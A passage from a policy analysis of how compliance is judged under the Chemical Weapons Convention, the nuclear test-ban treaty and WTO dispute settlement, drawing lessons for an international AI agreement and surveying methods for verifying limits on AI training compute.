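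Its criticism of the evidence was more substantial. The joint investigators never visited Khan Shaykhun, and many of their samples came through people in rebel-held territory, without inspectors monitoring them from the start. They did visit the airbase but took no samples there. The investigators replied that an armed group controlled the town and that someone had since filled the bomb crater with concrete. Samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin, and chemical analysis suggested that the sarin was made with an ingredient from Syria's old stockpile. A visit would have been better, but the chemical evidence did not depend only on the rebels' honesty. The later team asked to visit Syria but received no cooperation, so it too had to work from outside.

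The dispute over Douma, near Damascus, exposed a weakness in how the secretariat handled internal dissent. An attack there killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. A year later someone leaked an internal engineering assessment whose writer thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia presented this as proof that the secretariat had suppressed evidence. The Director-General replied that the assessment did not reflect all the information available to the investigation. In January 2023 the identification team reported that it had examined whether the attack was staged and found no solid evidence that it was. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, which released chlorine. The secretariat would have been easier to believe if it had published the dissent along with its reasons for rejecting it.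 Technical staff who investigate a disputed training run will probably disagree among themselves too, and their rules should provide for a dissenting report.

The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack and a week before inspectors first reached the scene. They blamed the Syrian government, and the OPCW took nearly five years to reach the same conclusion. American officials had also pointed to sarin, but inspectors found no trace of it. In both Syrian cases, states relying on their own judgement identified the right government much faster, but the same method had led to a serious error about Iraq.

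### What suspension achieved

Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either. The Conference could have gone further. Dorn and Scott list other rights it might suspend, including the rights to trade freely in chemicals, receive information from the organisation and call for a challenge inspection. The Conference cannot expel a party, which is sensible because an expelled state would no longer have to admit inspectors.

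The penalty did not change President Bashar al-Assad's conduct. Stronger measures would have needed Security Council approval, and Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons there in February 2017. A new government opened the country to inspectors only after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might have been linked to chemical weapons, far more than Assad had declared.

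For almost thirty years, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a common body that can determine compliance by majority vote. The United States argued against such a body in 1984 but later used it willingly against Syria. The arrangement produced careful findings that a great power could not block, but any serious penalty depended on that power. The parties have never had to judge a great power, and a two-thirds majority against the United States or China might be much harder to assemble than one against Syria.

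### A network that gives everyone the same data

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The United States and China have signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

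The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has nevertheless built more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, detect sound waves in the air or the oceans, or collect radioactive particles and gases. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that the data is available to all 188 signatories. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and has kept them running since it withdrew its ratification.

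Seismic stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Computers there estimate where and when each event occurred by comparing when its signals reached different stations. Analysts check the results, can mark events that look natural, and publish a bulletin. They do not declare that a country has carried out a test. Under the treaty's protocol, final judgements about any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

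A country with its own seismologists can analyze the raw data and reach a different conclusion from the test-ban organization in Vienna. Most other countries have to rely on the organization's bulletin or on another government's reading of the data, but they can ask an independent institute to check an accuser's claims. By contrast, America's allies had no shared record of the test flights of Russia's 9M729 missile.

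If the treaty entered into force, its parties would also have procedures much like those for chemical weapons, with some important differences.

| Procedure | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer another party's request for clarification | Ten days | 48 hours |
| Size of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Short-notice inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it within 12 hours | Needs 30 votes in favour within 96 hours |
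| Who judges afterwards | The Council and the Conference | Each state judges the recorded event, but the Council considers whether an inspection revealed a breach |

Who made the final judgment under the treaty would therefore depend on how far a case went. Each state would interpret the signals itself, and a government could ask for an inspection based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. After an inspection, the Council's members would have to consider compliance together. Dorn and Scott expected the Council to follow the chemical weapons body's example.

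To practise for that day, the organisation held a mock inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026 with 250 experts, including Russians, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It was the third exercise of its kind in 30 years. One team played the inspectors, another the suspected state, and others the governments that had asked for the inspection.

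### The allegation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told diplomats in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. In the speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave no yield for the 2020 explosion and no data. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that the United States had expressed concern about Chinese activities before but had never directly accused China of violating the CTBT.

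DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less than one packed tightly into the ground. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific study that put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nor, China's old test site. A 1,000-tonne explosion in such rock could look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the cavity for such an explosion would need a radius of about 20 metres and warns that radioactive gas might leak out through cracks.

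On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd said that the CTBTO's network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). He added that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, used the first part of this statement to reject the accusation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

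Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The station belongs to the common network, so the organisation in Vienna had the same recording. Floyd (2026) now reported that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at the time Yeaw gave. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

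Floyd's two statements are compatible, since the network can record a signal that is too weak to identify. But it was easy to read the first as clearing China and the second as a retreat. The organisation had made this more likely by overstating what the network could detect. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2025) had said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The technical staff of an AI agreement should publish what they cannot detect before anyone is accused, because after an accusation any limit they report will look like a favour to one side.

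### How far outsiders could check

Kitov's study helps explain how a signal could go unnoticed in the shared data for more than five years. In the region around Lop Nor, the Vienna bulletin is roughly complete only for events of magnitude 4 and above. Waves from a magnitude 2.75 event are about 18 times smaller than those from a magnitude 4 event. Kitov searched three days of recordings with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals similar to those of known past events. He found 30 candidates, while the bulletin listed only one event in the area. Judging by their timing, most of the 30 were probably mining blasts or other industrial activity. Kitov had only the date to go on and did not single out the event at 9:18. An accuser who can name the exact minute therefore adds useful information, even if everyone has access to the data.

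NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The compressional waves, which push and pull the ground, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions often produce that pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could not confirm or refute the accusation.

Nobody could locate the event precisely either. Yeaw said it happened at the Lop Nor test grounds. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts the network's two estimated locations more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, and by Floyd's coordinates they are almost 60 kilometres apart. The signals were so weak that the estimates could be far off, so the distance does not rule out a Chinese test. Satellite pictures did not help, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis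 of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

On 23 February Yeaw told the Geneva conference that the event was a "probable explosion" (Tribune Chronicle, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026), which was more cautious than his statement six days earlier. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they have not released, as DiNanno's claim about what the Chinese army was trying to conceal suggests.

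China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had indeed announced in October 2025 that America would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes an embassy spokesman calling the charge "political manipulation". But Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, note that China did not comment on the seismic events, which an American motive for lying would not explain.

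### What the shared data settled

Because of the network, other countries knew within days that something had happened at the time Yeaw named, and that the signal was far smaller than that of an ordinary nuclear test. They could also see that the public evidence was weaker than he had first suggested. Without the network, they would have had only an American assertion and a Chinese denial. But the data did not show whether the cause was natural, a conventional blast or a nuclear explosion, and could not rule out a larger test muffled by a cavity.

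The treaty provides for clarification and inspection in such cases, but neither is available until it enters into force. An inspection would now be of limited use anyway. Argon-37, one of the gases inspectors would look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so no measurable amount would remain from any test in 2020. Inspectors might still find a cavity or disturbed ground if they knew where to look.

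Both governments have helped keep the treaty out of force, so neither can easily complain about the lack of inspections. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a General Assembly committee's resolution on the treaty, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira.

The treaty leaves the final judgement to each state, but few states made one. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) found in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the non-aligned countries would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. For many governments, the data was too ambiguous to justify offending the United States or China, and no procedure obliged them to take a position. If the Executive Council had been able to vote on an inspection, its members would at least have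 had to say whether they thought the matter was worth investigating.

Sharing data from monitored data centres would give smaller countries a similar chance to check a great power's claims about a training run. The agreement would also need to let somebody demand an explanation when the data were unclear, which the test-ban treaty would allow if it were in force.

The United States has also been improving its own ability to detect violations. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that the United States accuses China of hiding. Better American analysis may settle for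 Washington whether a test took place, but other countries would have to trust its conclusion unless it shared the data. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has suggested technical talks with China and Russia on voluntary measures at their test sites. The three governments could start these talks without waiting for the treaty, and the talks might lead to evidence that the accused country had helped to collect.

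## How the World Trade Organization forbids members to judge for themselves

Under the test-ban treaty, each government makes the final judgement about a suspicious explosion. The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have instead agreed not to decide for themselves whether another member has broken the trade rules, and not to impose penalties on their own authority. A member with a complaint must bring a case before independent judges and accept their conclusion. For 25 years this system produced binding rulings, many of them against the largest economies. Since December 2019, a member that loses a case has usually been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges.

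### What Article 23 bans

The rule is in Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, which took effect with the organisation in 1995. Members who want redress for a breach must "not make a determination to the effect that a violation has occurred" except through the Understanding's dispute procedure. Any determination they do make must match the judges' findings. They also need the WTO's permission before they retaliate, unlike a state that takes countermeasures under general international law.

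Governments accepted the ban as part of a bargain. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a ruling took effect only if nobody objected, so the loser could block it. The United States sometimes responded by judging and penalising other countries under its own law. Under the WTO, the United States got rulings that the loser could not block, and in return it agreed to stop issuing its own.

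A dispute goes through six stages:

1. The complaining member asks for consultations. If they fail within 60 days, it may request a panel.
2. Three panellists hear the case. They serve as individuals and cannot be citizens of either side unless both agree. If the two sides cannot settle on names within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. The panel should report within six months, or nine at most.
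3. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. They have 90 days at most.
4. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts the report.
5. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it does not comply, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it.

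The Dispute Settlement Body normally decides by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. But it sets up a panel, adopts a report or authorises retaliation unless there is a consensus against doing so. A ruling can therefore be stopped only if the member that won joins in rejecting it. No large power has a veto, and the losing member cannot block a ruling by persuading its allies, as it might in a council that decides by majority.

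Large powers could accept this partly because the penalty for losing is limited. Only the winner may retaliate, and only up to an amount set by arbitrators. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to impose about $4 billion a year in duties over an American tax break for exporters. The EU began collecting some of them in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, but in 2007 arbitrators set its retaliation at $21 million a year, too little to put much pressure on the United States. American courts also do not enforce the rulings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, a ruling against an American law has no direct legal effect in the United States.

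### The American law that kept a right to judge

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 requires the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to determine whether other countries are denying American rights under trade agreements. In WTO disputes, the Trade Representative had to do so within 18 months of the request for consultations. The European Communities, the EU's forerunner in trade matters, complained that this deadline forced the US to judge before the WTO had finished. *United States – Sections 301-310 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1999), the WTO panel's report, found that 17 of the 26 cases decided by then had taken longer than 18 months.

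The Trade Representative had to make a determination by the deadline, but she could find that there had been no violation. American lawyers argued that a law that merely permits a breach is not itself a breach. The panel disagreed and compared the law to a sign put up by a farmer. Two farmers who have often quarrelled over trespassing agree to leave all future disputes to the police and the courts, and then one of them puts up a sign warning that trespassers may be shot. The panel thought the sign already went against his promise, even though he had not shot anyone.

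The United States nevertheless won. In 1994 its government had told Congress that it would base any finding of a WTO violation on rulings the WTO had adopted, and its lawyers repeated this commitment to the panel. The panel held that the commitment removed the threat in the law, but said this conclusion would no longer hold if any branch of the American government abandoned it.

The panel also decided that the word "determination" implies a more or less final decision, so a government may still hold a preliminary view and bring a case based on it. A similar clause in an AI agreement would leave intelligence agencies free to assess a rival's data centres. The State Department's yearly reports on arms control compliance would be harder to classify, because some of them state that another country is in violation. Drafters would have to specify whether a government may publish such a conclusion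 or only submit it to the common body.

### Tariffs on China

In 2018, after a Section 301 investigation into China's treatment of American technology, the Trump administration imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, and China brought a case at the WTO. The American Society of International Law's *No Unilateral Action* treats the case as a test of whether a state may retaliate when it considers that another has broken its commitments.

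The panel ruled against the United States on 15 September 2020, more than two years after the first tariffs took effect. Stewart (2020), in *WTO Panel Decision in United States*, explains that the tariffs discriminated against China and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised. American lawyers had argued that the tariffs fell under an exception in trade rules for measures that protect public morals. According to *WTO Panel Rules Against US Claim That Tariffs on Chinese Goods Are Justified as Necessary to Protect Public Morals*, the panel accepted that the values involved could qualify, but found that the United States had not shown that the tariffs were necessary to protect them.

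The case showed a way around Article 23. Section 301 also lets the Trade Representative act against foreign practices that she considers "unreasonable", whether or not they break a trade agreement. A government that never alleges a breach can claim that it has not determined one. China could still win because the tariffs broke other rules. A party to an AI agreement might likewise cut off a rival's supply of chips by calling the rival's AI policy unreasonable. A ban on unilateral determinations would not stop this unless the agreement also protected trade in chips between parties that comply.

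China won the case, but the tariffs stayed. The United States appealed on 26 October 2020, as AFP's *US appeals WTO ruling faulting Trump's China tariffs* (2020) reported. In their one-page notice, *United States – Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (WTO, 2020), American officials acknowledged that nobody could hear the appeal. In a statement published by China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, Chinese delegates accused Washington of ruining the Appellate Body and then using its paralysis to keep the ruling from taking effect. President Biden later raised some of the tariffs.

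### How the appeals stopped

The governments that designed the system prevented any single member from vetoing a ruling, but they required consensus to appoint appeal judges, so any member can block an appointment. The United States objected to one judge's reappointment in 2016 and blocked every appointment from 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a case.

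Under Article 16, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Since nobody can hear new appeals, they stay pending indefinitely, and diplomats call this an "appeal into the void". Any losing member can now file one, so all 166 members have something close to the old right to block a report. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the EU in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal division, has counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

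American officials say the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, which the procedure forbids. They listed 56 examples in October 2026. Some of their complaints have a basis. In its early years the Appellate Body exceeded its 90-day limit three times, once by 24 days. Rulings were also adopted automatically, so a losing government could overturn a bad one only if the winner agreed. But blocking every appointment denied appeals even to members that had no complaint about the judges. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), and the United States again refused.

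Panels still work because the Director-General can appoint panelists when the two sides can't agree on them. An AI agreement could have all its judges appointed the same way, or keep each judge in office until a successor takes over. It could also let a large majority of parties set aside a ruling, which would give a great power that dislikes the ruling a less destructive option than closing the court.

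### Substitute arbitration and Brazil's complaint

Some members have agreed to replace the missing judges among themselves. Article 25 of the procedure lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both consent and promise to abide by the award. Participants in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement consent in advance to use such arbitration for appeals. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In one of these appeals, arbitrators ruled for the EU in July 2025 in a dispute with China over patent lawsuits, partly overturning a panel that had sided with China. China had joined the arrangement voluntarily, so a great power will sometimes accept a binding judge, at least when only commercial interests are at stake.

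The arrangement covers only disputes between its participants. Brazil is a participant but the United States is not, so Brazil cannot use it to challenge US tariffs. After the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, his administration turned to Section 301. Feng (2026) reports in *巴西诉诸WTO挑战美国301条款，两项措施最高涉37.5%关税税率* that one investigation examined Brazil's electronic payment rules, ethanol market and illegal deforestation, among other things, and that another covered 60 economies. The resulting duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent took effect in July. About a sixth of Brazil's exports to the United States now face both.

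Brazil started a WTO case that month, arguing that the duties break both the tariff rules and the dispute procedure (Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026)). On 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel. It can object only once, so a panel will follow if Brazil asks again at a later meeting. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

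The system still works for some members. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed and settled eight other disputes themselves. In November, China and Türkiye asked to delay adoption of a report on Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles so that they could keep negotiating. Members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting of the organisation's main governing council produced no decision on reform.

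### When a state says its security is at stake

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in nuclear materials or arms, goods meant to supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" suggest that the member judges for itself, but members disagree about how much the clause lets it decide.

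In April 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled for the first time on whether a member can decide for itself that national security justifies trade restrictions. The case concerned Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia and the United States both argued that no panel could review such a decision. The panel decided that it could determine whether an emergency existed, because that is a matter of fact. Russia could define its own security interests if it did so in good faith, and could choose any measures that had some plausible connection with those interests. The panel found that Russia met these conditions and ruled in its favor.

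| Dispute | What the panel found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | There was an emergency, and the limits were justified | Members adopted the report |
| Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels (2020) | There was an emergency, but the failure to prosecute had no plausible connection with it | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void |
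| American steel and aluminium tariffs (2022, four complaints) | There was no emergency that could justify them | The United States appealed into the void |
| American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong (2022) | Tensions over Hong Kong did not amount to an emergency | The United States appealed into the void |

The treaty's wording partly supports the American position, and few governments would let three trade specialists decide what threatens their country. But if nobody can review a member's security claim, the member can exempt almost any tariff by calling it a security measure. The American steel tariffs, for example, applied to imports from Norway, a military ally. The 2019 panel's compromise seems sensible because it lets the state choose its measures but requires the emergency to be real, though the United States has rejected it even for steel.

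The United States would make the same claim much more forcefully about AI, and already has in response to a complaint that China filed in December 2022 against American export controls on advanced chips. It replied that the controls were matters of national security, which the WTO was not the place to discuss. If an AI agreement copied the GATT's security exception but left out the list of circumstances in which it applies, a party that exceeded the compute threshold could say that its armed forces needed the model, and no council could contradict it. The GATT also lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a party could refuse to show inspectors the records of any data centre.

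Arms control treaties, such as the ABM Treaty and New START, usually deal with the problem by letting parties withdraw. When a government withdraws, the other side is also freed from its obligations, whereas a government that invokes an exception can keep benefiting from the other parties' restraint. Drafters of an AI agreement would therefore do better to include a right to withdraw, with inspections continuing through the notice period, than an exception that each party interprets for itself.

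### Why trade remedies would not fit

The WTO can do without a veto partly because trade injuries can be measured in money. Arbitrators estimate the lost exports, and the winner imposes duties of the same value. An illegal training run has no obvious remedy of this kind. Letting the injured party carry out a forbidden run of the same size would double the danger, and no payment would make up for a model that escaped its makers' control.

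The first aim of WTO remedies is usually to get the losing member to withdraw the offending measure, and a member that withdraws it in time normally owes nothing for the harm already done. If an AI agreement used the same remedies, a developer that had finished a forbidden training run could keep the model as long as it immediately stopped doing such runs.

On the official timetable, a member that wins on appeal may wait 29 months or more from its first complaint before it can retaliate. Urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, move faster, but the panel stage alone can still take three months. The procedure does not provide for interim orders to suspend a measure while the judges deliberate. An AI agreement would need such a provision, like the Geneva Protocol's armistice clause, because a training run may last only days.

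The facts are also usually easier to establish in trade. Governments publish their tariffs, and the United States set out its duties on Chinese goods in public official notices. WTO panels may ask governments and experts for information, but they have no inspectors to search a building for something its owner denies having.

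## What evidence of a prohibited training run each judge would have

Unlike a WTO panel, whoever judged an AI agreement would have to find out what thousands of chips had been doing in a building whose owner may not want to let inspectors in. The test-ban network can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion in other countries, but computation sends no such signal abroad. Access to the building would not fully solve the problem. Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment, but as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, a data centre holds no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

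*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts verification methods by whose permission they need. A government can use some alone, while others need access from the suspected state, and a few need chipmakers to change their products. A government that judges its rivals by itself may have only the methods it can use alone, unless the agreement gives it inspection rights or data.

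### What a government can see from outside

A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the test included only four of these. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

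How much this matters depends on the limit. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100 H100s would take almost ten months to pass the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set their ban at 10²⁷ operations, which 100,000 H100s would take just as long to pass. A stricter limit may be safer, but a violation of it could fit in a building that no satellite would pick out.

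The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with difficulty.

Electricity records can also help, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States alone. The records belong to power companies in the suspected state, so a foreign government would need their cooperation or a spy. Customs data and bank transfers may reveal unusual chip purchases.

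*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such methods can show broadly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but do not reliably reveal what it computes. Intercepts and informants might reveal that, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), says one drawback of national intelligence is that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

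### Following the chips

Parties to most of the proposed agreements would declare their chips and data centres. A declaration is evidence only of what the owner admits, but inspectors can check it.

Factory records provide an independent count of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

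Chips that firms have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips performed like an H100, one per cent of them could exceed the MIRI limit in about three days.

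In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. One reason is that several small sites can increasingly be used together to train one model, so a search for large buildings may miss the run.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if the chip's secret key stays secure, and it shows where the chip is but not what the chip is doing.

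### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could use today's technology to count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, check how the machines are connected, and install cameras and seals. Scher and Thiergart argue that generous physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. To judge whether a party had exceeded a limit on total FLOP, though, inspectors would also need records or measurements.

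Power meters show how hard the chips worked, but a climate simulation can keep them as busy as a training run can. Ansari found no published figure for how often power readings would produce a false alarm. Programs that also consider network traffic and the activity of individual chips have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and researchers have not systematically tested such programs against operators who are.

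Re-running part of a declared computation gives better evidence. During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used next. A checker later picks one interval, repeats the computation from the saved starting point, and compares the result with the next saved copy. A match can confirm that the declared run took place as described, but not that the same chips did nothing else.

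Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the owner explains what the chips did, inspectors check samples, and everyone then considers whether the unexplained time was enough for a violation. Suppose a hall with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month, and its owner can account for 97 per cent of them. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in the remaining 216,000 chip-hours. That is below the MIRI drafts' limit for a new model but three times their limit for post-training. Over four months, the same monthly gap would be enough to exceed both limits.

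Staff may know things that no instrument records, such as why a manager wanted to hide a run. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays people who report financial misconduct, including three who shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. But a government with a secret AI project would be more likely to imprison an informant than to pay one. Regular private interviews could make it easier for staff to speak, though Baker and colleagues note that success would depend on how many people knew about the violation, how loyal they were, and how well they lied.

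The readiness ratings below draw mainly on Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can show | Whose permission it needs | Readiness in 2025–26 | What the judge could show others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Large sites, purchases, and sometimes plans or results | Nobody's | In use, but unproven against a hidden run | Satellite pictures, but seldom intercepts or informants' reports |
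| Declarations and chip registers | What owners say they have | The declaring state's | Declarations possible now; a full register needs some engineering | Most totals, though not always military sites |
| Tracking from the factory | How many new chips exist and where they went | That of chipmaking states and their firms | Trade data available; location checks need some engineering | Totals, but perhaps not customers' names |
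| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips, their connections, and signs of tampering | The host's | Ready | A signed report, with the host's secrets removed |
| Power and network measurement | How busy the chips were, and perhaps the type of work | The host's or its power company's | Rough power readings ready; identifying training is unreliable if the operator cheats | Power readings; raw network data could expose a model |
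| Devices on or beside chips | How much the chips computed, and perhaps whether it was allowed | The owner's, and for built-in devices the chipmaker's | Still needs years of research and installation | A yes or no answer, if others trust the device |
| Re-running declared computations | Whether a declared run happened as described | The developer's | Still in research; needs a secure place to do it | The result, without the model or its data |
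| Interviews and whistleblowers | Motives, orders and hidden sites | The host's for interviews; nobody's for a leak | Ready, with uncertain results | Testimony, if the witness can safely be identified |

Baker and colleagues believe that six largely independent methods, from chip security features to national intelligence, could eventually verify compliance, so if one failed, another would still work. But they expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. For the next few years, then, both a council and a government acting alone would have to rely mostly on methods that find equipment and people, and would know much less about what the equipment was computing.

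### What good data would leave to judgement

Even with complete records, inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model to answer questions. Both can run on the same chips. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of connections between chips, because training normally involves exchanging far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which can carry text but not the constant exchange of updates that training requires.

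Slow connections between groups of chips would work well for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which 128 H100s could not reach in several lifetimes. But at 40 per cent of full speed, those 128 chips would pass the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ on their own in about seven and a half months. Slow connections would therefore have to be combined with regular checks on what each group was doing.

Some kinds of training also consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer then adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. A project of 3 × 10²³ operations might spend 80 per cent of them on the attempts. If all the operations count, the project used three times the MIRI drafts' limit for post-training. If only the adjustments count, it used 6 × 10²² and is within the limit.

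A similar question is whether to count linked runs as one. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the work of training BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could appear as 58 runs of 10²² each. A judge could treat runs as one because they have the same owner, use the same data, or pass parameters from one to the next. The last test seems the most sensible because it follows the model itself. But if a developer abandons a run halfway and starts again, the discarded half adds nothing to the final model, and an inspector could not easily confirm that the developer had discarded it.

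Counting all the computation in a model's history would stop a developer from exceeding the limit in small steps. But it would also put a university in breach for slightly adapting DeepSeek-V3, which already exceeds the MIRI limit, even though adapting an existing model usually takes less than one per cent of the computation used in its original training. The MIRI drafts avoid this by setting a separate limit for post-training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI thresholds with three other sets, none of which includes a number for post-training, although one requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

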